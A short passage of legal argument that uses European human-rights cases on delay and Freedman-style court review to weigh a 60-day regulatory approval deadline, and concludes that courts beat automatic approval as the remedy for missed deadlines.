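Delay can make a lawful scheme unlawful. The Court found a violation when Croatian courts took more than five years over a divorce and left a man unable to remarry. It also rejected a Turkish rule that made divorced women wait 300 days before remarrying unless a medical examination showed that they were not pregnant, because it thought the wait served no purpose. A 60-day limit is defensible if the regulator uses the time to check something, but applicants need a remedy when officials miss the deadline. Automatic approval would let a dangerous design through because of a backlog. It would be better to let the applicant go straight to a court, where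 the regulator would have to justify withholding approval, much as *Freedman* required of film censors.
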